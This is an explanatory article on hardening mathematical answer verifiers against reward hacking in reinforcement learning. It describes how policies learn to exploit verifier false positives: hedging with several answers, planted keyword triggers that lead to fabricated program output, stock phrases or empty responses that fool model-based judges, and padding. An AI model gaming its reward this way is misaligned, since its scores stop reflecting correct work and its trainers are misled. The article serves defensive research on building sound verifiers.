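# Hardening mathematical answer verifiers against exploitation during reinforcement learning

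## How an answer verifier sets the reward and how a policy comes to exploit it

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model, called the policy, on problems whose answers a computer can check. The policy samples several attempts, called rollouts, at each problem. A verifier, which may be a set of hand-written rules or a second language model, compares each rollout with a stored reference answer and rewards those that match. Training then makes the policy more likely to write rollouts like the rewarded ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, traces the term RLVR to Tülu 3, a published training recipe, and the method's popularity to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. RLVR keeps costs low because no human has to mark the answers, and many researchers assumed that its reward would be hard to exploit.

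That assumption fails whenever the verifier accepts a wrong answer. Training then reinforces the wrong answer exactly as it would a right one, and the policy can drift from solving problems to producing whatever the verifier accepts, a form of reward hacking. Hardening a verifier means changing it, or the reward built on it, so that the policy no longer gains reward this way.

### One problem, eight rollouts

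Suppose a policy is asked for the probability that two fair dice have an odd sum, and the reference answer is 1/2. The policy writes eight rollouts, each with working followed by a final answer. For each rollout, the verifier extracts the final answer, usually from a box that the policy draws around it, and normalises it by removing spaces and formatting. It then compares the result with the reference answer and returns a reward of 1 for a match or 0 otherwise. Real verifiers follow the same outline. For problems from MATH, a large collection of competition-style questions, *Learning to Correct* (2026) uses a verifier that extracts the final boxed expression, normalises it, tests it for equivalence and returns 1 or 0.

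Suppose that the comparison is a plain match of strings, and that the eight rollouts come out like this:

| Final answer | Rollouts | Correct? | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | yes | 1 | +1.73 |
| 0.5 | 1 | yes | 0 | −0.58 |
| other values | 5 | no | 0 | −0.58 |

The last column comes from GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, the training algorithm that Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced. Earlier methods trained a separate model to estimate how much reward the policy should expect on a problem. GRPO uses the average of the group instead, and scores each rollout by how far it lies above or below that average:

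A_i = (r_i − mean) / std

Here r_i is the reward of rollout i, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group's rewards. With two accepted rollouts out of eight, the mean is 0.25. Two rewards lie 0.75 above it and six lie 0.25 below, so the variance is (2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625) / 8 = 0.1875 and the standard deviation is 0.433. An accepted rollout gets 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and a rejected one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Some implementations divide by seven in the variance, which gives 1.62 and −0.54. The formula in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) implies dividing by seven. The update then raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in the two accepted rollouts and lowers it in the other six.

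The rollout that ended in 0.5 was correct, but training penalized it as much as the five wrong ones. If one of the two accepted rollouts had been wrong, it would still have received +1.73, because the formula uses only the reward and does not check whether the answer is correct.

An accepted rollout's advantage depends on how many others in its group are accepted. If the verifier accepts six of eight rollouts, each of the six gets an advantage of 0.58. If it accepts only one, that rollout gets 2.65, the maximum for a group of eight. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes this effect to dividing by the standard deviation, which is small when nearly all answers to a problem are right or nearly all are wrong. So on a hard problem, where few rollouts are correct, a single wrong answer that the verifier accepts can get the largest possible advantage. If all eight rollouts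 receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

### Counting the errors

A wrong answer that the verifier accepts is a false positive, and a correct answer that it rejects is a false negative. An invented set of 1,000 rollouts shows how the usual measures relate:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 360 | 40 (false negatives) | 400 |
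| Wrong answers | 12 (false positives) | 588 | 600 |
| Total | 372 | 628 | 1,000 |

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, 12 / 600 or 2%. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct answers that it rejects, 40 / 400 or 10%. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, 360 / 372 or 96.8%, and recall is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, 360 / 400 or 90%. The hacked share is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, 12 / 372 or 3.2%.

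Precision depends on the policy as well as on the verifier. If the problems are harder and only 50 of the 1,000 rollouts are correct, a verifier with the same two error rates accepts 45 correct answers and 19 wrong ones, and precision falls to 70%.

Youden's index, written J, folds the two error rates into one number:

J = 1 − FPR − FNR

In the table J is 0.88. A perfect verifier has a J of 1, and one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a J of 0. The index matters for training because a correct rollout earns 1 − FNR on average and a wrong one earns FPR, so J is the average difference in reward between them. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what follows under GRPO. Let p be the probability that the policy answers a given problem wrongly. In their simplified model p changes over time as

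dp/dt = −η · (J / σ) · p² · (1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. Apart from J, every factor is positive as long as the policy is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so the sign of J alone sets the direction. Above zero, wrong answers die out, and a noisier verifier mainly makes this slower. At zero nothing improves. Below zero, correct answers die out. Rad and colleagues checked the boundary by adding artificial errors to the rewards while they trained a model of three billion parameters on Python programming tasks, and the turn came where the equation puts it.

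The equation assumes that a verifier is equally likely to accept any wrong answer, whatever the response looks like. Under that assumption, a fairly poor verifier is good enough. But real verifiers' errors result from how people build them.

### Rules and models

A rule-based verifier uses hand-written rules to extract answers, normalise them and check whether they are equivalent. Simple verifiers compare strings. More elaborate ones parse LaTeX, the typesetting code in which models write formulas, and test whether two expressions are mathematically equal. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested three widely used rule-based verifiers on the answers of a strong reasoning model. All three had precision above 99%, but their recall was lower and fell to 78% on a difficult dataset.

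A rule-based verifier therefore typically errs by rejecting a correct answer, as in the dice example, where "0.5" fails to match "1/2". Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured such errors by rewriting reference answers without changing their value and counting the rejections. One string-based verifier rejected 25% of the rewrites that involved fractions and decimals. Another verifier parses LaTeX, and 93% of its failures on the forms of answer it is meant to handle came from whitespace and punctuation. A full stop after a correct expression could cause a rejection.

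A model-based verifier is a language model that reads the question, the reference answer and the response and returns yes or no. It can recognise that 3 hours equals 180 minutes without a hand-written rule for units. Generative verifiers write out reasoning before the verdict, while discriminative ones output the verdict directly.

Model-based verifiers can accept responses that contain no mathematics. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a range of verifiers with such responses. General-Verifier, a generative model trained to verify answers, accepted a response with no visible text on 66.8% of MATH problems. Huang and colleagues ran similar tests and found generative verifiers much easier to fool than xVerify, a family of discriminative ones. They suggest that a misleading response can steer the reasoning a generative verifier writes out, whereas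 xVerify gives only a verdict. But xVerify misses some correct answers. Its three-billion-parameter version recognised 78% of the correct answers that a rule-based verifier had rejected.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, say that, as a rule of thumb, rule-based verifiers reject too many correct answers and model-based verifiers accept too many wrong ones. Their measurements on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, fit this pattern. As Gupta and Joshi report them, a rule-based verifier had no false positives and 10.4% false negatives (J = 0.90), while a model-based one had 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives (J = 0.50). There are exceptions in both directions. Gupta and Joshi also cite a reward model that accepts only 2% of wrong responses but rejects 39% of correct ones, and some rule-based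 verifiers also accept wrong answers.

### Three families of exploit

A policy can collect reward for wrong answers in three main ways, and each goes through a different part of the verifier.

Hedging means giving several candidate answers so that one of them may match the reference answer. Some verifiers might accept a response if any candidate matches. If a policy's best three guesses have a 40%, 30% and 10% chance of being correct, it can then double its chance of reward, from 40% to 80%, by listing all three. Model-based verifiers have the same problem, and the xVerify prompt that Lyu and colleagues reprint includes a rule for responses with more than one answer.

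Quirks in a verifier's parsing and equivalence rules can let particular wrong answers pass as correct. Xin tested a verifier that treats two numbers as equal when they differ by no more than one part in ten thousand. The verifier rejected every off-by-one answer when the reference answer was below 10,000, and accepted every one it judged when the reference answer was 10,000 or more. Xin did no training, so this audit doesn't show whether a policy would learn to exploit the flaw.

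Only model-based verifiers can be swayed by stray symbols, gibberish, stock phrases that open a solution without giving one, or assurances that the answer is correct. Zhao and colleagues found false-positive rates of 80% or more for some pairings of phrase and verifier, and commercial models from leading laboratories were also susceptible.

### Why a fixed test is a poor guide

Testers usually measure a verifier's false-positive rate on responses gathered in advance. That rate describes only those responses, and the policy's responses change during training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) defines the quantity that RLVR maximises as the average probability that the verifier accepts a response, with no separate term for correctness. Each update moves the policy towards responses that the verifier has just accepted, including any wrong ones. The policy can therefore come to exploit the verifier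 without any intent to do so, provided it produces accepted wrong answers by chance often enough for the updates to add up.

Training also searches through a large number of responses. Even in the small experiments by Lyu and colleagues, each run lasted 300 steps with 256 rollouts per step, or 76,800 responses. A kind of response that the policy writes once in a thousand attempts would appear about 77 times in such a run, even if it never became more frequent.

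*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random verifier errors from systematic ones, which the coin-flip model does not do. Random errors occur at a constant rate throughout training, whatever the response contains. Systematic errors depend on the question and the response, so a policy can learn to cause or avoid them. The trigger is the feature of a response that makes a verifier accept it, whether or not the answer is right.

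Suppose all 12 false positives in the earlier table of 1,000 rollouts share one trigger. Training rewards these responses, so the policy writes the trigger more often, until 300 of 600 wrong answers contain it. The false-positive rate has then risen from 2% to 50%, even though the verifier has not changed. The original J of 0.88 was an average over responses that mostly lacked the trigger. When the trigger is present, the verifier accepts right and wrong answers alike, so J has always been zero for those responses.

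Egashira and colleagues observed this in arithmetic training with a verifier they designed to accept wrong answers close enough to the right one. Within about 50 steps, its false-positive rate had risen to nearly 1. Huang and colleagues found a related problem in a verifier with no deliberate flaws. They fine-tuned a small generative model for verification, which raised its precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62 on a fixed test. Their policy exploited the fine-tuned verifier, but a run with the original showed no exploitation.

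Not every flaw has this effect, because the policy gains no reward from a trigger it never writes. A false positive is exploitable if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it, and these are the errors that hardening has to remove. A verifier that rejects everything has no false positives, but no policy can learn from it, so the aim is to reduce exploitable false positives without adding too many false negatives. J alone is not enough to decide how many are too many, because it does not measure whether the policy can exploit the errors. Suppose that a stricter rule removes all 12 false positives from the table but rejects another 100 correct answers, which lowers J from 0.88 to 0.65. The stricter verifier would be worse if the 12 were scattered accidents, but it may well be the better one to train against if they share a trigger that the policy can produce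 often enough.

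## Which false positives a policy learns to exploit

Besides random errors and exploitable false positives, verifiers make systematic errors that affect only one problem. If the stored reference answer is 14 but the true answer is 12, the verifier accepts 14 every time. Learning to answer 14 there doesn't help the policy on other problems, whereas exploitable triggers usually work on many.

Gupta and Joshi grouped the studies in their survey by type of verifier error. Random errors mostly slowed learning. Errors that the policy could not trigger gradually lowered accuracy or did little harm. In one study they cite, accuracy fell by 1.5 points when researchers replaced 10% of the reference answers with the model's own typical mistakes, and by 9.8 points when they replaced all of them. Exploitable false positives could stop training well short of its goal or ruin the policy. Which type a given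 fault belongs to depends partly on what the policy already writes, so reading the verifier's code is not enough to classify it.

### Planted errors in decimal arithmetic

The clearest evidence comes from Egashira and colleagues, who deliberately added errors to an otherwise perfect verifier. They used sums of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, because a program can always compute the true answer. The problems came from Reasoning Gym, a library that generates them automatically. They trained two base models that had not yet learned to follow instructions, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, using DAPO, a close relative of GRPO. Each run lasted 500 steps, with 256 rollouts per step. With the perfect verifier, the average reward rose from about 0.2 to about 0.9.

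Each further run used a verifier with one planted error. This flawed verifier set the reward used for training. The perfect verifier scored the same rollouts separately, and its score, the oracle reward, measured the policy's true performance. The table shows how often a single attempt was correct on 500 new problems after training. Before training, the figures were 20.6% and 16.2%.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
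|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% | delay |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% | delay |
| Rejects correct answers with a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% | delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | plateau |
| Accepts any response with a certain agreeable opening word | 64.3% | 54.3% | plateau |
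| Accepts any response that names a certain programming language | 0.6% | 2.0% | collapse |

In a delay, the oracle reward lags behind the clean run but ends up close to it. In a plateau, it rises and then levels off clearly below the clean run. In a collapse, it falls, here almost to zero. These labels are approximate, since OLMo3-7B's run counts as a delay even though it finished 13.5 points below the clean run when the verifier rejected half its correct answers.

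In another experiment, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, which at first meant nearly all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to confuse the language detector. Both then improved at math.

The pattern held across three random seeds and two other training algorithms, although one plateau declined slightly toward the end. It also appeared in a shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter model.

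### Why near misses cost less than a keyword

In one run the verifier accepted near misses, and in the other it accepted the programming keyword. In both, the policy reached a point where the verifier accepted almost everything, but the runs ended very differently because the policy had to do different things to get there.

A policy has to do most of the arithmetic correctly to get within 10% of the right sum, so training improved its arithmetic and did not push it to unlearn what it knew. Learning stopped once nearly every rollout was close enough, because the rewards within each group were then equal.

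With the keyword, the policy learned to write the kind of response in which the word normally occurs, program code followed by made-up output, rather than just adding the word to its usual solution. In one example, the correct sum is 79.637, but the response gives −33.054 as the output of a program that never ran. The verifier gave the same reward for any number, so the policy stopped calculating the sum. The agreeable opening word did far less damage because it usually comes before an ordinary worked solution, and the policy kept writing those.

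The false-positive rate at the start of training poorly predicted these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues found that a run could collapse completely even when the initial rate was very low. They also tested one-sided versions of the near-miss rule, which accepted near misses only above the right answer or only below it. A one-sided rule accepts strictly fewer wrong answers, so a static test would rate it as the better verifier. But it produced worse policies, especially with OLMo, probably because it taught them to overestimate or underestimate.

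Accepting near misses is not always the milder fault. When the team repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, training collapsed at every tolerance they tried except the tightest, one part in ten thousand, where it plateaued. They suggest that this model could already get close to the right answer, so rewarding closeness gave it no incentive to improve. The mathematical verifier that Xin audited also has a tolerance of one part in ten thousand, and a training set full of long decimals would expose this weakness more than one of small whole numbers does.

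### Conditional advantage and initial frequency

To predict which triggers do the most harm, Egashira and colleagues defined the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

C(t) = (1 / |S_t|) · Σ A*_i, summed over the responses i in S_t

S_t is the set of responses that contain the trigger, and A*_i is the advantage response i would have received from the perfect verifier. C(t) is positive when responses with the trigger tend to be better than the rest of their group, and negative when they tend to be worse.

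In a group of eight rollouts with two correct, a perfect verifier would give each correct rollout an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, as in the dice example. If phrase A appears in one correct and one wrong rollout, its conditional advantage in this group is (1.73 − 0.58) / 2 = +0.58. If phrase B appears in two wrong rollouts, its conditional advantage is −0.58.

Suppose the verifier has a fault that makes it accept anything containing the phrase. If the phrase is A, it accepts three rollouts, two of them correct. If the phrase is B, it accepts four, and half the reward goes to wrong answers. If training continues until every response contains the phrase, the verifier accepts everything and learning stops. The policy is then about as accurate as responses with that phrase were at the start, which is one in two for phrase A and zero for phrase B.

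How common the trigger is at the start matters too. The team sampled 10,240 responses from a base model, picked out three-word phrases that occurred in 5% to 15% of them, and carried out about 60 training runs, each with a different phrase as the trigger. Four of the runs show the pattern:

| What the phrase does in a response | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final oracle reward |
|---|---|---|---|
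| Carries a running total to the next step | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| Introduces the first addition | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| Announces a check | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| Repeats part of the instructions | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Both phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau. Even the rarer one spread, because it appeared alongside correct solutions that training was already reinforcing. When the conditional advantage was negative, the outcome depended on the phrase's frequency. The phrase that announces a check dropped out of use, and the policy did as well as under a perfect verifier. The phrase from the instructions took over, and the policy ended up repeatedly copying its instructions without answering.

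A policy may be less likely to learn a rarer trigger phrase because the phrase has fewer chances to earn reward before correct solutions, which mostly omit it, displace it. In these runs, each problem had a group of four rollouts. If a phrase appears independently in each rollout, one with a frequency of 12.8% appears in at least one rollout in 42% of groups, while one with a frequency of 5.9% does so in 22%.

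A conditional advantage of −0.13 is also smaller than it may look. If the policy solved every problem 20% of the time, responses with the phrase would be right about 15% of the time. The collapse to 0.02 came from one behaviour among those responses, which an average taken before training could not isolate.

Gupta and Joshi summarise the loss of accuracy as following the product of conditional advantage and initial frequency. The four runs do not fit that summary. Their products, in the order of the table, are +0.033, +0.011, −0.008 and −0.017, and the run at −0.008 lost no accuracy while those on either side of it did. It is safer to look at the two numbers separately. A frequency of 6% is not a safe limit for a harmful trigger either, since the team tested no phrase rarer than 5% and found the trend less consistent for single words.

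### Loopholes that policies leave alone

Policies never learned to exploit some of the planted triggers. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote the programming keyword during training, so that fault had no effect on it. Rules that accepted any response within a certain range of lengths were also hard to exploit. In most of those runs the false-positive rate stayed below 0.3, and it rose to around 0.5 mainly when the range was wide. Ranges near 300, the average length responses settled at under the perfect verifier, were the easiest to hit.

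Policies are less likely to exploit a trigger that works only some of the time. When the programming keyword earned its reward 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the policy did not exploit the keyword at all. If responses with the keyword are never correct, they earn an average of 0.5 at that rate, while a policy that works out the answers can earn 0.9.

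Gupta and Joshi describe a similar spread in a study of a model-based verifier that graded responses against a list of criteria. Its designers planted eight biases. Policies discovered six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two.

All of these faults were artificial. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied a verifier that people use in practice, though for programming rather than mathematics. MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks, has about three tests per task, and an extended version adds about a hundred more. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 tasks for 400 steps, once with the original tests as the verifier and once with the extra tests, and repeated the comparison with five random seeds.

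The weaker tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward during training. On tasks that the policy had not trained on, the two versions were only 0.20 points apart, and Zhang put the upper bound on the gap at 0.75 points. The policy also did not come to rely on the leaks. The hacked share, which counts every accepted program that failed the extra tests, averaged 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 of these programs and confirmed that 48% were wrong. Much of the rest was due to faults in the extra tests, differences of convention or time limits.

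The policy received reward for wrong programs. In 12% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the extra tests, so all the positive advantage went to false positives. But the untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs, and training seems to have preserved these mistakes without adding to them. On the task with the largest persistent leak, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so the policy had not settled on a single exploit.

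Zhang then trained two other models, deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, for 800 steps and again found no growth in the hacked share. The result is firm for the deepseek model, but the test on the Llama model had a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four points. The policies were small, the tasks were short, and the longer runs used the same 250 tasks, so a larger policy might behave differently.

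### One wrong answer on many problems

A wrong program that passes the tests for one task is useless on the next, which may be why Zhang's leaks did not spread. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) tested the effect of wrong answers that work on more than one problem. They trained a very small transformer (101,706 parameters) on 64 single-digit multiplications, and it could give any of 100 two-digit answers. For every problem, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong one. The researchers changed only how many problems shared the same wrong answer, so the false-positive rate in a static test was identical throughout.

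The hacked share started at about 13%. It fell to 2.5% during training when each problem had its own wrong answer. When all 64 problems shared one wrong answer, it finished at 16% on average, but the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56% and the median was below the starting value. The share clearly grew at three times the learning rate, by 60 points on average, and under GRPO with groups of eight, by 66 points.

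This happens because a model uses the same parameters for every problem. A reward for the wrong answer on one problem makes that answer more likely on others as well, and a rejection makes it less likely. Let u be the fraction of problems on which the verifier accepts the wrong answer, and V the fraction of all responses that it accepts. Before any division by the standard deviation, an accepted response has an advantage of 1 − V and a rejected one has −V. If the policy gives the wrong answer equally often on every problem, the net push on it is proportional to

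u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

A wrong answer that the verifier accepts on half the problems therefore becomes more common while the verifier accepts 30% of all responses, and less common once it accepts 80%. The policy's use of a single loophole can rise early in a run and fall later.

The formula gives only a direction, because it covers one of several effects and policies do not spread their mistakes evenly. In the experiments, whether a wrong answer became more common depended on how much of the model's tendency to give it fell on problems where the verifier accepted it. The learning rate also had an effect, and at the two highest settings even a wrong answer that the verifier accepted on only one problem became more common. Sharing one model across problems did seem to cause the main pattern, though, since the pattern disappeared when each problem had its own copy of the model.

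They also compared two repairs to a verifier that accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 problems, plus a different wrong answer on each. One repair removed the shared answer and the other removed the 64 separate ones. Each eliminated 64 accepted errors, so a static test would score them equally. After training, the policy was 98.7% accurate with the first repair and 90.9% with the second. At the higher learning rate, the gap widened to 38 points. A control model with no shared parameters also showed a gap of about six points, so parameter sharing explains little of the 7.8-point gap but most of the 38-point one.

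Li and colleagues suggest that Zhang's leaks belong at the narrow end of this scale, but they have not measured this. The match is also imperfect, because narrow leaks shrank in their model while Zhang's stayed level. Applying the scale to mathematical training is an even larger extrapolation, because a shared mistake in the small model is an identical two-digit string, whereas in a language model it would be a shared way of answering. By analogy, a wrong reference answer is a narrow leak, and a stock phrase that sways a model-based verifier on any problem is a wide one.

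### Verifiers that err towards acceptance

The direction of a verifier's errors may matter as well as their reach. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained models of about four billion parameters to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. A good explanation names the features of the request that settled the decision and leaves out the others. The program has only 124,416 possible inputs, so a computer can calculate any explanation's true score.

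One flawed verifier checked that the named features were enough to settle the decision but did not penalize irrelevant ones. Over 150 steps the policy learned to pad its explanations, naming an average of as many as 8.6 of the ten features by the end of one run. In the run the team describes most fully, the verifier's score reached 0.94 while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the true score instead raised it to 0.87. Another verifier, with one rule missing from its copy of the program, scored explanations too low but mostly ranked them correctly, and policies trained with it reached true scores of 0.84 and 0.88.

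The team could anticipate this without a policy. They wrote sample explanations of known quality, then measured how often a verifier preferred the worse of two (its selection error) and whether it scored explanations too high or too low on average. At the same selection error, verifiers that scored too high did 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too low. Verifiers that score too low can still do harm. One with heavy random noise left the true score at 0.64. The size of the effect is uncertain. Padding lowered the true score in all ten replication runs, but by 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original experiment.

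Arunkumar and colleagues assume that mathematical verifiers are exact, but measurements by Xin and by Huang and colleagues contradict this. The results from Arunkumar and colleagues apply to these verifiers only by analogy. The closest parallel is hedging, where a policy gives several candidate answers. If any matching candidate earns the reward, adding another carries no penalty, just as adding an irrelevant feature carried none in their study.

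### Which loopholes to close first

A static test ranks loopholes by how many false positives each one causes. Suppose 10,000 sampled responses include 320 wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Wrong reference answers on 60 problems account for 300 of them, and the other 20 are responses that list several candidate answers, each response on a different problem. The test would rank the wrong reference answers first. But each of those can earn false reward on only one problem, while listing candidates could earn it on almost any, so the verifier's handling of multiple answers should be fixed first. The wrong reference answers still need correcting because they also reduce accuracy.

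Models differ in which false positives they reach, so the samples have to come from the model about to be trained. The keyword that ruined two base models did not harm a model that never wrote it. Even if a trigger is missing from 10,240 sampled responses, its true rate could still be about 0.03%, which would mean about 22 appearances in a run of 76,800 responses.

A trigger's payoff depends on how reliably it works, how many problems it works on, and how much correct work survives in the responses that contain it. Triggers that replace the mathematics deserve priority over those that accompany it because they can reduce accuracy to zero, and in the decimal sums, such collapses were far harder than plateaus to repair with occasional steps using a perfect verifier. A partial repair may be enough, since the policy ignored the programming keyword when it worked only half the time. However, that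 result comes from one task, and a patch that blocks half the responses in a sample will not have the same effect if the policy can learn which half gets through.

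## Rules that accept exactly one answer in a fixed format

A strict rule-based verifier selects one part of the response as the final answer before comparing it with the reference answer. It ignores the rest of the response, so listing several candidate answers doesn't improve the model's chance of reward.

The order of those two steps protects the reward. In the earlier example, listing guesses with a 40%, 30% and 10% chance of being correct helped only because the verifier compared all of them with the reference answer. If the rule picks one candidate by its position, the response earns the reward at most 40% of the time, because only one guess counts and the best one has a 40% chance of being correct. The rule can use any position, as long as the choice doesn't depend on the reference answer.

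### First, last or only answer

Most verifiers take the last answer in a response. The verifier for DAPO's training problems, which is part of the open-source reinforcement learning library verl, does this in both of its modes. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.dapo_math_verifier* is an adapted copy. In the default mode, the code finds the last "Answer:" label, normalizes the rest of that line and compares it with the reference answer as a string. In strict mode, it finds the last box and compares the contents exactly as written.

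Math-Verify, a library from the AI company Hugging Face, is more permissive than DAPO's strict mode. It searches the whole response for formulas and plain expressions, converts them to symbolic form and tests for mathematical equality. It tries later matches first, according to the copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms. *ReSPO* (2026) used DAPO's strict mode for the training reward and Math-Verify to evaluate the finished models.

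Grading the last answer suits models that reason at length. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *xVerify* that such responses contain intermediate results and that models sometimes overturn their first conclusion. A rule that grades the first boxed answer would reward an answer that the policy later abandoned.

The strictest option is to reject any response with more than one box. This leaves no doubt about which answer to grade, but it also rejects responses that box an intermediate result as well as the final answer, or that box a corrected answer after an earlier one.

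Some verifiers have a fallback for responses in the wrong format. *SuperRL* (2025) takes the last number in the response if there is no boxed answer, and XTuner, a training library, offers the same option for grade-school word problems under the name "flexible". The fallback still yields only one candidate, but the policy no longer has to state an answer, because the verifier treats the last number in the response as one.

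### Six responses under four rules

Suppose a question asks for a length in centimetres and the reference answer is 12. The table shows how four rules treat six responses. The response with two boxes gives both values as alternatives without choosing one, so it counts as wrong.

| Response | Correct? | Any value | First box | Last box, exact text | Only box, one number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
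| One box containing 12 | yes | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Two boxes, 14 and then 12 | no | false positive | rejects | false positive | rejects |
| One box containing "12 or 14" | no | false positive | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| No box, ends "the length is 12" | yes | accepts | false negative | false negative | false negative |
| One box containing "12 cm" | yes | accepts | accepts | false negative | accepts |
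| Boxes 12, then revises it and boxes 14 | no | false positive | false positive | rejects | rejects |

The any-value rule accepts a response if any number in any box matches the reference answer. If there is no box, it uses the last number in the response. The first-box and only-box rules remove units before comparing. The third rule is DAPO's strict mode.

The any-value rule makes no false negatives here, and a static test made up mostly of honest responses would favour it, but it is the only one of the four rules that rewards hedging. Under the last-box rule, a policy that writes 14 and then 12 gets a false positive, but it earns the same reward as it would for writing 12 alone, so it has no incentive to add the extra box. The same is true of the first-box rule's false positive.

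A fallback can undo this protection if its use depends on the reference answer. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026), a post comparing ways of marking the same responses, describes one verifier that looks for a box only if it finds no "Answer:" line. This fallback is safe because the verifier chooses which answer to mark without using the reference answer. Another verifier in the post accepts a response if either the box or the "Answer:" line is correct. If a policy trained against it had one guess with a 40% chance of being correct and another with a 30% chance, it could put one in each place and collect reward 70% of the time. The post used this verifier for validation and for filtering rollouts, in a method that imitates a teacher model instead of maximising a reward, so the weakness didn't matter there.

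### Reading only the end of the response

DAPO's verifier keeps only the last 300 characters of a response. A comment in NVIDIA's copy gives efficiency as the reason and 159 characters as the length of the longest answer in MATH-500. Strict mode keeps only the last 100 characters, so it could never accept that answer. The limit is harmless for whole-number answers unless the policy adds such a long remark after its box that the box falls outside the kept text.

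The window also makes the last-box rule safer. Suppose the correct answer is 12, and a policy boxes 12 halfway through its working but then concludes, without a box, that the answer is 14. The last box in the full response contains 12, so the response would earn the reward. If the verifier searches only the final 100 characters, it finds no box and rejects the response. It also rejects a response in which the policy boxes an early guess as a fallback and then runs out of space.

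Other verifiers use the structure of the response instead of its length. The MATH parser in PyTorch's reinforcement learning library reads the answer only from between a pair of answer tags. A reward function in NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.environments.rewards* checks for a tag and a box, then grades the contents of the box with Math-Verify. If a model marks where its reasoning ends, a verifier can ignore everything before the marker and apply the only-box rule to the rest. The policy can then try and discard any number of answers while it reasons, but must give exactly one afterwards.

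### Matching the type of the reference answer

A single boxed answer can still contain several values, so a verifier that expects one number should reject a list, a range or an "or", even when one of the values is right. If the reference answer is a list, such as the two roots of an equation, the response should give exactly those values. Otherwise a policy could pad the list with guesses.

Comparing whole strings automatically rejects an answer that lists alternatives, since "12 or 14" is not the string "12". But normalising the strings before comparison can remove this protection. DAPO's default mode keeps only the first formula between dollar signs on the answer line and ignores any others. It therefore accepts some responses that a person would mark as evasive, though adding a second formula doesn't improve a response's chance of being accepted. The same mode deletes a list of unit words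 without checking them against the question, which lets "12 cm" match "12" but also makes "12 hours" match "12 minutes".

Math-Verify deliberately accepts some answers whose type differs from that of the reference answer. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) lists answers that an earlier verifier rejected and Math-Verify accepts, including "k = 1" for 1, "100%" for 1 and 0.333333 for one third. This leniency is sensible in a benchmark, but in training each exception might also let a wrong answer pass. Rounding is the clearest case, because 0.333333 is wrong if the question asks for an exact value. According to SourcePulse's *Math-Verify by huggingface*, a third-party summary, Math-Verify treats numbers and chains of solution steps differently depending on which side of the comparison is the reference answer, to prevent reward hacking.

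### Restricting the dataset to integers

Verifiers need most of these rules because mathematical answers come in many forms. *DAPO* (2025) avoided this problem by selecting and rewriting competition problems so that every answer was an integer, which produced a dataset of about 17,000 problems. It modelled this format on AIME, an American competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. If the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, it used a language model to change the question to ask for a + b + c.

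A verifier can compare integers exactly. It needs no numeric tolerance, so answers that are close but wrong fail, and no algebra system that might crash or simplify incorrectly. To check the answer's type, it only has to confirm that the box contains a single integer.

The rewriting can make the verifier accept wrong answers or reject correct ones. If the original answer is (3 + √5)/2, the new reference answer is 3 + 5 + 2 = 10. A policy that swaps the 3 and the 2 gets (2 + √5)/3, which is wrong, but the verifier accepts it because the sum is still 10. If a policy finds the right value but writes it as (6 + √20)/4, the sum is 30, so the verifier rejects a correct solution unless the new question demands the simplest form. These faults are among the less dangerous kinds because they affect one problem at a time.

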